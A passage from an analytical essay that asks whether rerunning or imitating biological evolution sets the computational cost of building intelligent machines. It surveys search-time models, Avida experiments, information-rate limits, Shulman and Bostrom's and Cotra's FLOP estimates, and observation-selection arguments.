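To find a word of L letters from an alphabet of K letters, the player needs roughly K times the logarithm of L rounds. In Wilf and Ewens's example, the word has 20,000 letters, one for each gene, and the alphabet has 40. There are about 10^32,041 possible words (the paper prints 10^34,040), but the player needs only about 414 rounds. Wilf and Ewens give 390 because they keep only the largest term.

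The example also shows how much the model's assumptions favor fast evolution. Wilf and Ewens chose K = 40 by assuming that each gene acquires 250 new mutations a year across a population with a million births, and that one mutation in 10,000 is an improvement. A round therefore stands for a year, and the population would replace all 20,000 of its genes with better ones in about four centuries. The calculation leaves out the many generations that a better gene takes to spread, and Wilf and Ewens acknowledge that chance eliminates many good mutations before they can spread. A more serious limitation is that the model assumes each correct letter is an improvement whatever the other letters are. It shows only that evolution can be fast when this assumption holds.

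### Landscapes with and without a slope

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, a founder of the theory of description length, tried to prove that evolution works without assuming such a simple landscape. In his model, the organism is a single computer program, and its fitness is the size of the whole number it computes. Finding short programs for ever larger numbers is closely related to the busy beaver problem, so there is always room for improvement but no fixed recipe for it. A mutation is also a program, which takes the current organism and produces a new one, and short mutations are more likely than long ones.

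*On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) compares his results for three strategies. To reach an organism of N bits, exhaustive search takes about 2^N mutations. A designer who already knows the structure of the answer and applies the right mutations in the right order takes about N. Random mutation with improvements kept takes between N^2 and N^3. For 80 million bits, that range is 6 × 10^15 to 5 × 10^23 mutations, well below Baum's n^4. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) reports that Abrahão later proved a similar result, about n^2 (log n)^2 mutations, for programs with limited running time.

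These are the closest thing to the algorithm that Baum didn't provide, but they depend on two unrealistic features. Comparing a mutated program with its parent requires knowing whether the new program will ever stop, which no computer can work out in general. Chaitin's model uses an *oracle*, an imaginary device that always has the answer, and his paper *Life as Evolving Software* has a section called "Hidden use of oracles". His mutations are also far more powerful than a copying error in DNA, since a single one can rewrite the whole organism. When he allowed only changes to single bits, he could prove only an exponential time.

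Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, asked how long a population takes to discover a new function when the landscape has no slope, meaning that no sequence outside the target works well enough for selection to favor it. The target, the set of sequences that work, can be very large. If a gene of 1,000 letters works when at least half of them match an ideal sequence, about 10^538 sequences work, but they make up only about 1 in 10^64 of all sequences of that length.

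A population that wanders at random also tends to drift away from such a target. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence matches the ideal at about a quarter of its positions. When half the letters are right, a random mutation has a 1 in 2 chance of spoiling a correct letter. It has a 1 in 6 chance of repairing a wrong one, because it must hit a wrong letter and then pick the right one of three replacements. Harmful changes are therefore three times as common as helpful ones, and the two balance only when the match has fallen to a quarter. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that if the target requires more than a quarter of the letters to match, the expected time to reach it grows exponentially with gene length, even for a population that starts a few steps away. For comparison, bacteria have had fewer than 10^14 generations since life began.

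If one population needs exponential time to find a target, a polynomial number of separate populations that start far from it will almost certainly fail too. Recombination, the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, reduces the time by at most a factor proportional to the length of the sequence. Some functions may be common enough to appear in random sequences, as ATP binding does, but Chatterjee and colleagues doubt that this is a general solution for long sequences.

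Chatterjee and colleagues propose that evolution can find a new function by repeatedly starting close to it, which they call a *regeneration process*. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident, and one copy can keep doing the old job while the other changes. Suppose the spare copy has 1,000 letters and is two changes away from a useful new function. There are 3,000 possible single-letter changes, so the chance that its next two changes are the ones it needs, in either order, is 2 in 9 million. Most copies will drift permanently away from the target, but if duplication keeps supplying new ones, about 4.5 million should be enough on average. The number of attempts grows as the square of the gene's length when two changes are missing, and as the cube when three are. The process works even without selection along the way. But it requires evolution to have already solved a similar problem,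 so it explains how one function can lead to another better than it explains how the first function arose.

For some targets, getting closer to the right design does not improve performance until the design is exactly right. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant treated evolution as a kind of learning in which the only feedback is how well each variant performs overall. He asked which behaviours could evolve in a polynomial number of generations with populations of polynomial size. Under suitable conditions, a rule such as "act when these signals are all present" can evolve, but a rule that depends on whether the number of active signals is odd or even cannot. If the correct odd-or-even rule uses fifty signals that are on or off at random, a creature that uses only some of them, even 49, will be right half the time. That is no better than guessing, so selection has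 no basis for favouring it over a creature that uses none.

### An experiment with evolving programs

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues directly tested how much partial solutions matter. They used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, make copying errors and compete for computing time. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 let it copy itself and 35 did nothing. With 26 possible instructions at each position, there are about 5.6 × 10^70 programs of that length, so specifying one takes about 235 bits.

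A program ran faster if it could perform any of nine logical operations on two strings of 32 bits. Simple operations doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, increased it 32-fold. A program performing EQU outputs a 1 wherever the two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ, and it earned nothing if any of the 32 bits was wrong. Only one of the 26 available instructions carries out a logical operation, and EQU requires at least five uses of it. The shortest program for EQU that the team could write by hand had 19 instructions. No single mutation could enable the ancestor to perform even the simplest of the nine operations.

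Each population had 3,600 programs and ran for nearly 16,000 generations, based on the ancestor's speed of reproduction. When the team rewarded all nine operations, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The team also tried removing the reward for one or two of the simpler operations, with ten populations for each of the 36 combinations. EQU evolved at least once under every combination, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall. When the team rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though they went through more programs, about 21.5 million each on average, compared with 12.2 million for those with all the rewards.

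The successful populations had searched only about 1 part in 10^63 of the space. They succeeded because they could build EQU from parts that were already useful. In the most closely studied population, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Removing any one of 35 of them would have destroyed the ability, but 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler operations. The final step was a single mutation in 19 of the 23 populations and a double mutation in the other four. The populations also took many different routes, with 51 to 721 steps between the ancestor and EQU, and no single simpler operation was present in every case.

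The route to EQU included steps that lowered fitness. The closely studied line reached EQU at its 111th step, and 18 of the steps up to that point were harmful. One step before EQU appeared, a mutation destroyed one of the simplest operations and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the team reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation immediately before it.

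In *Evolution*, a commentary on the experiment, Barton and Zuidema (2003) point out that this would happen much less often in most living things. A harmful mutation lasts for only about 1/s generations, where s is the fraction by which it reduces fitness, so the second mutation has to arrive quickly. The ratio of such pairs to single helpful mutations is about μ/s, where μ is the mutation rate at the second position. For a mutation that halves fitness, this ratio is 0.5% at Avida's rate of 0.0025 errors per instruction. At the mammalian rate of about one error per 100 million DNA letters, it is about two in 100 million.

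One objection is that the team made EQU reachable by choosing rewards that led up to it. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that the runs without them failed, as the theory predicts. This defends the theory well, but it doesn't establish that useful intermediate stages exist for any particular organ or ability. For the argument about intelligence, the experiment shows that the same target in the same space can be easy to reach or out of reach, depending on what the search rewards along the way.

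### How much selection can learn in a generation

Bits can also measure how fast evolution accumulates the information in a design. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura defined the genetic information in an organism as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. If selection spreads a variant from one individual in a thousand to the whole population, the population gains about ten bits. As the variant spreads, individuals without it leave fewer descendants. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), J. B. S. Haldane showed that the total number of such losses doesn't depend on how strong the selection is, and Kimura noticed that this total equals the information gained.

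Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, had already turned this into a rate. If L is the loss of fitness that comes with replacing old variants by better ones, selection gains L/ln 2 bits per generation. He estimated L at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits. He thought the total might be about 10^8 bits over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, when most major groups of animals appeared. That is close to Baum's 80 million, so even at this slow rate evolution would have had time to gather a design of the size Baum proposed.

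Later writers disagreed about whether the limit is so low. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* recounts how the physicist David MacKay used information theory to show that selection gains information faster with recombination than without it. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022) defends a slow rate against MacKay's model, using the example of an innovation that needs 40 new bits and raises fitness by 20%. The paper splits the innovation into ten stages of four bits and 2% each. At each stage, one individual in 16 has the right variant, which takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten successive stages take about 1,300 generations, so the rate is about 0.03 bits per generation.

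Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measured information by how far selection shifts the likely outcomes of evolution away from what would happen without it. In each generation,

information gained ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. C measures, in bits, how unequally the members of the population reproduce. The limit is about N times Kimura's, and in many species N is in the thousands or more.

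The gap arises because strong selection is wasteful. If only carriers of a new variant reproduce, the variant takes over in one generation, but most of the cost of selection goes into making it spread fast. Weak selection only improves the variant's odds, but at a much smaller cost, and it can act on many positions in the genome at the same time. Hledík and colleagues calculated that a population of 10,000 with a modest C of 0.03 could in principle gain 600 bits per generation, or 6 × 10^8 bits in a million generations. They doubt this ever happened, because some selection was probably strong and some of it reversed earlier gains.

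There may also be a limit on how much information a genome can keep. The online essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argues that at one error per 100 million letters, a genome with 100 million useful letters gets about one harmful mutation per copy, and that selection needs a death to remove each one. It concludes that complex organisms probably reached their limit within 100 million generations and have since only exchanged old complexity for new. But one death can remove many slightly harmful mutations at once. In a simulation by Hledík and colleagues, a population of only 40 maintained 88 bits across 1,000 positions, less than a tenth of a bit at each, with very little variation in fitness. The older limits are more relevant without recombination. Hledík and colleagues say the general limit on maintaining information is still an open problem.

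These rates make evolution look both effective and extremely wasteful. If 10^35 creatures produced 80 million bits, evolution used about 10^27 creatures per bit. A test with a yes-or-no result can supply up to one bit, so an ideal searcher could find the design in 80 million tests. Nobody knows how to devise such tests, since each would have to rule out half the remaining possibilities. Still, the comparison shows that a search doesn't necessarily need to try as many creatures as evolution did.

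### Searching over meaningful parts

Baum thought that evolution became better at searching over time by changing what a single mutation can do. Most random changes to a computer program ruin it, but Baum cites mutations that give a fly an extra pair of wings in place of its balancing organs, or legs in place of its antennae. The misplaced parts are complete, so these mutations produce new arrangements of working parts, even though the flies are not improvements.

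Control genes make this possible. One called *ey* in effect means "build an eye here", and the Hox genes help determine which part of the body grows where. Once such genes existed, small changes in when and where they were active could lengthen the legs or enlarge the brain without redesigning either. Baum suggests that animal body plans have since evolved mostly through changes in how existing genes are regulated.

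His other example is the limb. An engineer might specify the bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels separately, and then a longer bone would be useless unless the other three changed to match. If each of the four changes had a one in a million chance, the chance of all four together would be 1 in 10^24. In an animal, only the bones grow to anything like a plan. Muscle cells attach to whatever bone is there and grow with use, nerves extend until they reach muscles, and blood vessels grow towards tissue that lacks oxygen. A mutation that lengthens the bone therefore produces a working longer limb, and the chance of success stays at one in a million. The limb also takes fewer bits to specify, because the genome contains no separate plan for each nerve and vessel.

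Baum expected selection to favour arrangements like these. The genes that exist today come from lineages that adapted to one disaster after another, so they should include genes that make adaptation easier. He gave sex as one example. He suggested that the stretches of DNA that interrupt genes are another, since they may help recombination exchange whole working units, though this idea was controversial when he wrote. Selection can't plan for future needs, so an arrangement has to benefit its carriers' descendants before it is lost.

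This part of his account supports both sides of the argument about engineers. It implies that searching over good building blocks can take far less work than searching over single letters, and Baum's own project depended on that. But evolution ran for billions of years before Hox genes appeared, so an engineer who starts without good building blocks might have to do the work of finding them first.

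### Why the landscape can be climbed

A sceptic can accept all of this and still ask why there should be a path of increasing fitness from the first cells to human brains. Barton and Zuidema concede that population genetics doesn't explain this. It predicts how a population will change given the fitness of every variant, but those fitness values have to come from elsewhere.

One reason for optimism is the number of directions in which evolution can move. Drawings of fitness landscapes have two horizontal dimensions, and with so few it is easy to get stuck on a low hill. A bacterium with 5 million letters of DNA has 15 million neighbours that differ by one letter. If each had an independent chance of one in a million of being better, the chance that none was better would be about 3 in 10 million.

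High dimensions are not enough, however. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) shows this with the NK model, a family of artificial landscapes in which the researcher decides how strongly the letters of a genome affect one another. If the letters have independent effects, as in Wilf and Ewens's game, the population always reaches the best genome, after changing about three-quarters of its letters. If every letter affects the value of every other, the heights of neighbouring genomes are unrelated. Each step up then leaves far fewer neighbours that are better still, and the climb ends after about ln(3L − 1) improvements, where L is the number of letters in the genome. With 5 million letters, the population stops after about 17 improvements on a minor peak near its starting point, having changed only one letter in 300,000.

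Real genomes fall between these extremes. Interactions between letters are common throughout them, but they can't be as strong as in the worst case, or evolution would have stopped almost at once. The landscape must therefore be fairly smooth, meaning that similar genomes usually produce similar organisms. Some of this smoothness comes from physics and chemistry, since a slightly altered protein often folds and behaves much like the original. If Baum is right about limbs and control genes, evolution itself produced some of it too.

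A simple experiment suggests that a search space doesn't need much special preparation for evolution to improve designs step by step. Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* uses rules for updating patterns of cells, of the same general kind as Rule 110. The search starts with a rule that makes every pattern die out immediately, and changes one randomly chosen entry in the rule at a time. It keeps a change if the pattern lasts at least as long as before but still dies out eventually. This process can reach rules that produce elaborate, long-lived patterns, through different sequences of mutations. Keeping changes that don't affect the pattern's lifetime helps, because the search can move through equally good rules until it finds a better one. Nobody designed these rules to be easy to evolve, although surviving a long time on a grid is a much easier task than thinking.

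Another proposal is that mutations favour simple, regular structures. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) built on Chaitin's model to test this on artificial genetic networks, represented as grids of 0s and 1s. Networks evolved towards their targets significantly faster when the researchers biased mutations towards grids with short descriptions. Quanta Magazine reports that most experts doubt whether living things work this way, since nobody has identified a natural mechanism that would create the bias. The computer scientist Lee Spector added that rewarding simplicity can backfire, because it may remove apparently useless material that later generations could have used.

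Landscapes also change while organisms climb them. Barton and Zuidema note that evolution constantly shifts its own targets, as when competitors become partners. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, a follow-up to the Avida experiment, attributes complex traits to contests between evolving organisms. A peak for one generation may be a slope for a later one whose rivals have improved.

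None of these answers proves that a path to intelligence had to exist. At least one did, but observers on any planet where intelligence evolved would find the same, so such paths could be common or rare in fitness landscapes like ours. Even if they are common, they run through a space of genomes, where cells and bodies give small changes meaningful effects. Changing an ordinary program one instruction at a time is much less likely to produce gradual improvements, so a programmer would need a different kind of design space to search as evolution did.

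## What it would cost to repeat evolution on computers

As Hsu pointed out, running a brain takes a different amount of computation from finding its design. Both are usually measured in *FLOP* (floating-point operations), each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. According to Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, simulating a neuron for one second with a very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP. A human brain has just under 10^11 neurons, so simulating all of them would take about 10^14 FLOP per second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so simulating a brain that learns for thirty years would take about 10^23 FLOP.

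That is the computing power needed by someone who already has the design. Finding the design by rerunning evolution would also require simulating the brains of all the insects, worms and fish that lived along the way, over a billion years. The fourth premise is that this takes more computing power than engineers can get.

### Counting neurons

Counting creatures, as Baum did, is a poor guide to the cost because nearly all creatures are microbes. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar organisms alive today, compared with 10^19 insects. Microbes have no neurons, and engineers who have electricity don't need to evolve the chemistry that powers cells. (Baum might object to leaving microbes out, since he thought that the way early evolution organised the genome made later searches easier.) Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons:

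total FLOP = neurons alive at one time × seconds × FLOP per neuron per second

Shulman and Bostrom began by estimating the number of insect neurons. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, a fruit fly has 100,000, and most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If every insect had as many as a fruit fly, there would be 10^24 insect neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals. They assumed a simulated period of a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, which is longer than nervous systems have existed.

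The third quantity is by far the most uncertain, because it depends on how much detail the simulation needs. Their figures for different kinds of model give these totals:

| How the simulation treats neurons | FLOP per neuron per second | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Models whole groups of them together | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple model of each neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 4 × 10^47 |
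| Divides each neuron into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom wrote that a computer would have to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second to finish in a year. The upper figure matches the table, but their inputs give 10^34 for the lower one, a thousand times more than they printed. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, a supercomputer would have needed about 120 years to reach the corrected lower figure and nearly 190 to reach the upper one.

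The total also depends on which brains the engineers have to simulate. Before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them, or a ten-millionth of the total for all animals. Simulating only the human line, over the six million years since it separated from the chimpanzees, would take about 2 × 10^35 FLOP with the very simple model. But engineers could start from that point only if they already had something like an ape's brain.

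### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra used a similar estimate to forecast when people would be able to afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation needed for training with six biological quantities, or "anchors". The lifetime anchor, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains, is the computation a human brain performs as it matures. The *evolution anchor* is the computation performed during evolution since the first neurons.

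Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out Cotra's calculation:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second for each animal = 10^41 FLOP

In this calculation, the average animal has about as much computing power as a nematode, a tiny worm, and all the animals alive at one time together perform 10^25 FLOP per second. Shulman and Bostrom estimated 10^25 neurons, so the two estimates nearly agree if each neuron needs only one FLOP per second. A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so Cotra's use of 10^16 seconds makes the total about three times too low, but the uncertainty about the animals is much larger.

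Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10% in her forecast. She treated 10^41 FLOP as a soft upper limit because she assumed that human designs and training methods are at least as efficient as natural selection. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, would reduce the weight to 3% because evolution is a very inefficient way to search.

### Simulating the surroundings

Both estimates count only what happens inside brains. Animals evolved in the real world, and a simulation would have to provide a world for them. Jennifer Lin, a critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, points out that it would also need bodies with senses and limbs, and a way to represent the range of brains that could evolve. She thinks running all this might take a significant part of the total computation.

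Estimates of this extra computation differ enormously. Nuño Sempere's estimates range from 5 × 10^27 to at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, a negligible addition to a total of 10^41. But simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would raise the total to about 10^60.

A rough calculation shows why the answer depends on the detail required. If simulating the brains takes 10^25 FLOP per second, using as much again for their surroundings would only double the total. The Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre would get 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second, and a plot ten metres square would get about as much as a good graphics card provides. That is enough to simulate a detailed virtual landscape. But dividing the same computation among 10^21 worms leaves only 10,000 FLOP per second for each worm's surroundings, which is too little to simulate much physics.

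Shulman and Bostrom thought that an artificial setting designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a close copy of nature, and that testing an animal's abilities could take far less computation than simulating its whole life. They also considered letting robots compete in the real world, which would require no simulation, but repeating the important stages of evolution might then take millions of years.

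Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out how crude a simulated world could be and still produce intelligence, but they made little progress. They also noticed that such an estimate would defeat the purpose of the anchor, which was to rely on what evolution did rather than speculate about what it could have done in a cruder world.

Ahuja and Schmidt turned instead to a method based on energy. Ege Erdil had estimated how much computation the sunlight reaching the Earth could power if every operation used the least energy that physics allows, and got 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt substituted the efficiency of the human body and got 2 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure. These numbers look much too low. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 joules of sunlight a second, or 5 × 10^33 joules in a billion years. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the sunlight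 could power about 2 × 10^54 such operations. One FLOP takes many bit operations, but far fewer than the billion or so needed to bring this total down to Erdil's figure. His figure is closer to what one year of sunlight would allow, so this method does not give a reliable limit near 10^41.

### What evolution's success says about the difficulty

Others have used the same history to argue that machine intelligence is feasible. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared it to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible before people achieved it. Shulman and Bostrom quote a more formal version from 2010, in which the philosopher David Chalmers argues that if evolution could produce human intelligence by mechanical means, without a miracle, as it did, then people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

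The argument requires some reason to think that people can soon do what evolution can do. One possible reason is that they could rerun evolution on faster computers, but Shulman and Bostrom thought this might require shortcuts that reduce the computation needed by as much as thirty *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. Another possible reason is that a problem solved by a blind process can't be extremely hard, so engineers will find their own method. Both reasons depend on the assumption that producing intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution.

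The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not show that evolution is likely to produce it. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, because small improvements lead all the way from simple nervous systems to human brains. Or there might be no such path, and intelligence might evolve on only one planet in 10^1000. Because of an *observation selection effect*, any observer would live on a planet where intelligence evolved in either case, however unlikely that was.

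The objection also affects how much computation rerunning evolution would take. If the Earth was very lucky, a faithful rerun would nearly always fail, so engineers would have to simulate many planets to get one success, and the evolution anchor would be too low. Ahuja and Schmidt list a correction by Erdil of up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor to as much as 10^47 FLOP. If evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in 10^1000, a correction of that size would be far too small.

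The strength of the objection depends on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. Someone who finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms then has to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

One approach, the *self-sampling assumption*, is to reason as if one were picked at random from all the observers who exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are, so if she learns she is in one of those rooms, she should favour heads by 100 to 1. Some philosophers add the *self-indication assumption*, which gives more weight to hypotheses under which more observers exist. Before she checks her room number, this makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. The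 two effects cancel, so once she knows her room she should consider heads and tails equally likely.

The self-indication assumption strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. Evidence that made it a trillion trillion times more likely that intelligence is hard to evolve would barely reduce that advantage. Many people will distrust an argument that draws such a strong conclusion from so little. The same assumption makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, provided that there was any prior chance of this. Without this assumption, the existence of human beings doesn't settle how easily intelligence evolves, and the answer has to come from the details of evolutionary history.

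### What evolved more than once

The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors acquired whatever intelligence requires, but not that anything similar evolved in other animals. *Convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability, is therefore evidence that the ability is not extremely hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools. A captive crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may match the non-human great apes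 in some respects. So, at least once simple nervous systems existed, complex learning and memory can't have needed extraordinary luck each time they evolved.

But these animals may owe their abilities to a lucky inheritance from their common ancestor. Nervous systems evolved only once, according to Shulman and Bostrom. Eyes developed separately in many lines, but all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which the common ancestor already had. Octopus brains might also work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program can beat any human at chess but is useless for other tasks. And human-level intelligence has evolved only once, although this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to reach it may become the dominant tool-user, as humans have, and prevent others from following.

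The timing of our appearance also suggests that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, which would make the Earth a lucky exception. The physicist Brandon Carter noted that there was no reason to expect the two times to be close. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we would probably have appeared earlier.

The same reasoning limits how many improbable steps evolution needed. In one model, evolution must complete n "hard steps" in a row, each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the chance that they finish within a fraction f of the available time is f^n. Earth may have 1.1 billion habitable years left out of about 5.5 billion, so f is about 0.8. Robin Hanson, an economist who studied this model, calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of such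 planets would have finished as early as ours. With a hundred, the figure would be about two in ten billion. The model also makes it very likely that there was at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

Evolution could still have involved a few hard steps, each extremely improbable, and the timing would look much the same. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence perhaps moderately supports the argument for feasibility. The support is strongest for the period after the first nervous systems appeared, which they suspect matters most to engineers. If the luck came earlier, in the origin of life or of complex cells, it may have little to do with how hard it is to design a mind.

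### Why engineers might need far less

If the Earth's history was not a fluke, the computation needed to repeat it is an upper limit on what engineers would need, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often works against it. In very dangerous surroundings, animals die before they can benefit from learning. Much selection acts on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that have always been fatal also keep recurring, and evolution can get stuck on a poor design that a person would see how to improve.

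Engineers running an artificial version could avoid all of this, and they could set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom thought this would greatly reduce the computation needed, but could not say whether by "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". They still doubted that the reduction would be enough to make the method practical. Fast computers alone would not make it practical to evolve an artificial mind either.

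People also disagree about whether such a high limit tells engineers anything useful. The online post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that algorithms for abstract reasoning can't be too complicated, since evolution found them by trial and error and fitted them into a brain that runs on about ten watts. A commenter replied that this limit was not very useful, because evolution had an "unimaginably vast" amount of computation available in the physical world. The post's author answered that a few billion years of wasteful trial and error on one planet was not so much, and that people have designed engines and computer chips, which evolution never produced.

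These examples weaken the fourth premise as a reason for pessimism. How hard it is to evolve something is a poor guide to how hard it is to design when people understand the principles involved. This applies to minds only if people can understand their principles well enough to design one.

### Writing the learning algorithm directly

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that engineers will write the learning algorithm themselves. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can learn and reason about any subject as people do.) He contrasts this with an automatic search that does most of the design work and finds a complete mind whose workings the programmers don't understand, as evolution found the human brain.

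Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome with the code that programmers write to train a system. A person's learning over a lifetime then corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained system. The engineers who write the code take over evolution's role, so evolution has no counterpart in the machine's training. If he is right, the computation they need is closer to the 10^23 FLOP of a single lifetime than to the 10^41 of evolution, although their failed experiments will add to it.

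Byrnes argues that people should write the learning algorithm and let it find the details, mainly because of which programs suit automatic search. A search has to run its candidates many times, so it works best on programs that take little computation to run, and it is most worthwhile when the program is too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises objects in pictures fits both conditions, because it can process thousands of images a second and needs a huge amount of detail about what things like trucks look like. By contrast, a learning algorithm may have to run for weeks on a large computer before anyone knows how good it is, and Byrnes thinks it needs only a few general principles.

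Byrnes adds that engineers have usually designed things themselves rather than evolving them. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't develop their aircraft through random variation and selection. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms he lists. Automatic searches had adjusted some of the algorithms' settings, such as the number of layers in a network, but he doesn't count this as evolving an algorithm because people still created the overall design.

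He considers the objection that evolution should not have needed billions of years to produce a technological civilisation if the learning algorithm is so simple. He replies that a good learning algorithm also needs a suitable size, goals and surroundings. Early humans had no culture full of ideas to learn from. Sharing ideas and listening to them were each of little use without the other, a problem programmers don't face.

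The argument depends on his claim that learning algorithms are simple, and it is much weaker if Baum is right that the mind has many modules. Past inventions show that people can design useful learning algorithms, but not whether they can design one good enough for general intelligence or how many experiments that will take.

### The gap between the anchor and real budgets

Engineers at Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable models at the time, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outside estimates had been far higher. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the figure includes the later stage of training, in which models practise tasks and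 receive rewards. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest models could have used more, since the figure covers only "most" models, and considers 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one of them.

Cotra's 10^41 is fifteen orders of magnitude larger than 10^26. Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give a gap of between fifteen and twenty-six orders of magnitude. If computers became ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, as they did when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, closing a gap of even fifteen orders of magnitude would take about a century.

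The gap in money is just as striking. Anthropic told Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, that one of its earlier models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If $30 million buys a full 10^26 FLOP, the evolution anchor would cost $3 × 10^22. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would need about 750 billion years to pay for the evolution anchor.

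So the fourth premise is correct about a straightforward rerun of evolution. Nobody has enough computing power for one, and the uncertainties in the estimates are unlikely to change that. But this doesn't show that a machine needs 10^41 FLOP to become intelligent. The Claude models can write code and solve scientific problems, and training them took about a thousand times the computation in the simplest estimate for a human lifetime. That is roughly the 10^26 FLOP it would take to simulate thirty years of a human brain with the more realistic model of a neuron. Whatever the models still lack, they acquired these abilities with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to rerun evolution, though they learned from text that people had written.

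The comparison is uneven because 10^26 FLOP covers only the training of one finished model, while evolution's total includes all its failures. Including engineers' failed experiments and the years of earlier work they build on would close little of the gap. If Anthropic had spent the whole $10 billion on training and experiments, and nothing on serving customers, it would have bought about 3 × 10^28 FLOP at the price assumed above, still more than twelve orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

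Kaplan says the models needed so little computation because algorithms have improved rapidly, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). This fits Byrnes's view that engineers can replace much of evolution's search by designing better ways to learn.

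## Whether theorems rule out finding an intelligent program

An estimate of how much computation a search needs applies to one method, and a better method could need less. A theorem could give the pessimists a stronger argument by showing that every possible method is too slow. Several writers believe they have such a theorem, or something close to one.

The attempts go back to the early 1970s. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, begin with James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. Lighthill blamed the field's disappointments on the *combinatorial explosion*. He argued that the number of ways to combine items in a program's store of knowledge grows so fast that it soon cancels out any gain in computer power.

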